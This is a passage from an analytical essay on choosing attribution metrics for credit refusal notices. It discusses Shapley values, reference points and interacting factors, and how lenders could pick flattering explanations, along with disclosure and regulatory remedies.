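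Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who narrowly passed. This comparison also suits the notice's educational purpose, because it shows applicants where they fell short of the standard. The official interpretation supports this choice too, since one method it accepts is to compare the applicant with the average scores of applicants at or slightly above the passing mark.

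Its other example method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, and the two methods can disagree. In the loan example from the start, the refused applicant earned 50, owed 20 and had 3 years in the job. Suppose applicants who just reach the pass mark of 450 earn 55, owe 15 and have 2 years in the job on average.

| Factor | Against all applicants | Against applicants who just pass |
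|---|---|---|
| Income | −40 | −20 |
| Debt | −30 | −30 |
| Years in job | −50 | +10 |

A notice with one reason would name years in the job under the first method and debt under the second, even though the second method counts this applicant's years in the job as a strength. I find the second answer more useful to this applicant, but the official interpretation permits both. Shanklin and colleagues argue from the rules and their purposes, so an experiment is still needed to show whether applicants respond better to notices based on the nearer reference.

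### Two factors that matter only together

Interactions between features are harder to settle. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of the available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds from correcting it alone |
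|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley procedure splits the joint effect equally, so a two-reason notice names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would help the applicant more than correcting either named one. If the applicant were 3.5 past the approval line, fixing utilisation alone would be enough for approval, but fixing late payments alone would not. If the lender had the wrong figure for utilisation, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

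The Shapley split avoids counting the same 4 points twice. This justifies the procedure if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. But the notice doesn't report any shares, and the regulation doesn't define "principal reasons" that way.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. Suppose instead that the lender adds a penalty of 8 if an applicant has a short history or high utilisation, and this applicant has both. Correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors get 0 and the notice omits the largest penalty on the application. The Shapley procedure gives each factor 4, so the notice lists both.

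Comprehensiveness would work better than either ranking in both examples, because it measures the effect of correcting all the named factors together. In the first example, the best two-reason notice names late payments and one of the interacting factors, for a fall of 7 compared with 5.5 for the Shapley notice. In the second, it names both interacting factors, for a fall of 8. But in the first example, naming credit history or utilisation gives the same score, so the notice might still omit the one with the error. Using comprehensiveness also assumes that the applicant can correct every factor listed, but a credit history only gets longer with time.

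Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking has to explain why dividing up joint effects should determine what applicants learn, and how the resulting notice helps them. They don't propose a replacement, and they leave two parts of their three-part scheme, the rule for judging each comparison and the way of combining the results, for later work.

### One standard or many

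If every use has its own metric, researchers may no longer be able to compare explanation methods across papers. This drawback is smaller than it seems, because papers that report the same metric with different baselines already aren't comparable. Papers about the same use could still share a metric. For example, researchers working on credit notices could agree on the reference, the grouping and the number of reasons. Their results would then be more comparable than faithfulness scores with unstated settings.

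Guo and colleagues describe a test from decision theory, based on work by the statistician David Blackwell, for whether one source of information is at least as valuable as another for every possible payoff. In the example with four kinds of applicant, the attribution for income is at least as valuable as the attribution for debt by this test, so the officer should prefer it whatever a default costs. Many pairs of explanations can't be ranked this way, because which one is more valuable depends on the payoff. The ranking also applies to only one unknown, here whether the applicant will repay. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender uses debt needs the attribution for debt, even though it is useless to the officer.

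A more troubling objection is that a provider who can choose the metric can choose a flattering one. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that the ambiguity of explanations can let providers select ones that are hard to contest. In the loan example, this would be easy even with a reference exactly on the approval line. The lender could compare the refused applicant with someone identical except for 4 more years in the job, and the explanation would attribute the whole 40-point gap to years in the job. If the reference differed only in having 10 thousand more in income, the explanation would attribute the whole gap to income instead.

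A lender could also hide a factor completely. If it secretly used postcodes in its scoring, it could always pick a reference from the applicant's own postcode, and the postcode's contribution would be zero. A faithfulness test that used the same reference would not detect this.

One reply is to make providers publicly state and defend their choices. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report the full specification of a faithfulness metric and justify it, so that others can examine both. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. They identify five kinds of assumption behind the methods, including what it means for a feature to be absent, what the reference is, and which altered inputs count as nearby. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, so a heatmap or ranking means little unless its publisher reports them.

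Disclosure would expose the postcode trick to an auditor who knew what to look for, but few refused applicants could spot it. A checklist also can't stop a provider from trying twenty references and writing a plausible defence of the most convenient one. A lender would find this much harder if it had to fix one rule before seeing the results and apply it to every applicant. Averaging over everyone who narrowly passed would also help, because the lender couldn't pick a convenient individual. An auditor could then rerun the notices with other defensible references and count how often the reasons change.

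A single compulsory metric for all uses would also limit the provider's freedom, but it would give many users the wrong test. It would probably be better for someone other than the provider to set one standard for each important use. Regulators already do part of this for credit notices by requiring accurate reasons and giving examples of acceptable methods. They could go further by saying which of the two averages lenders should use and how a notice should treat factors that matter only together.
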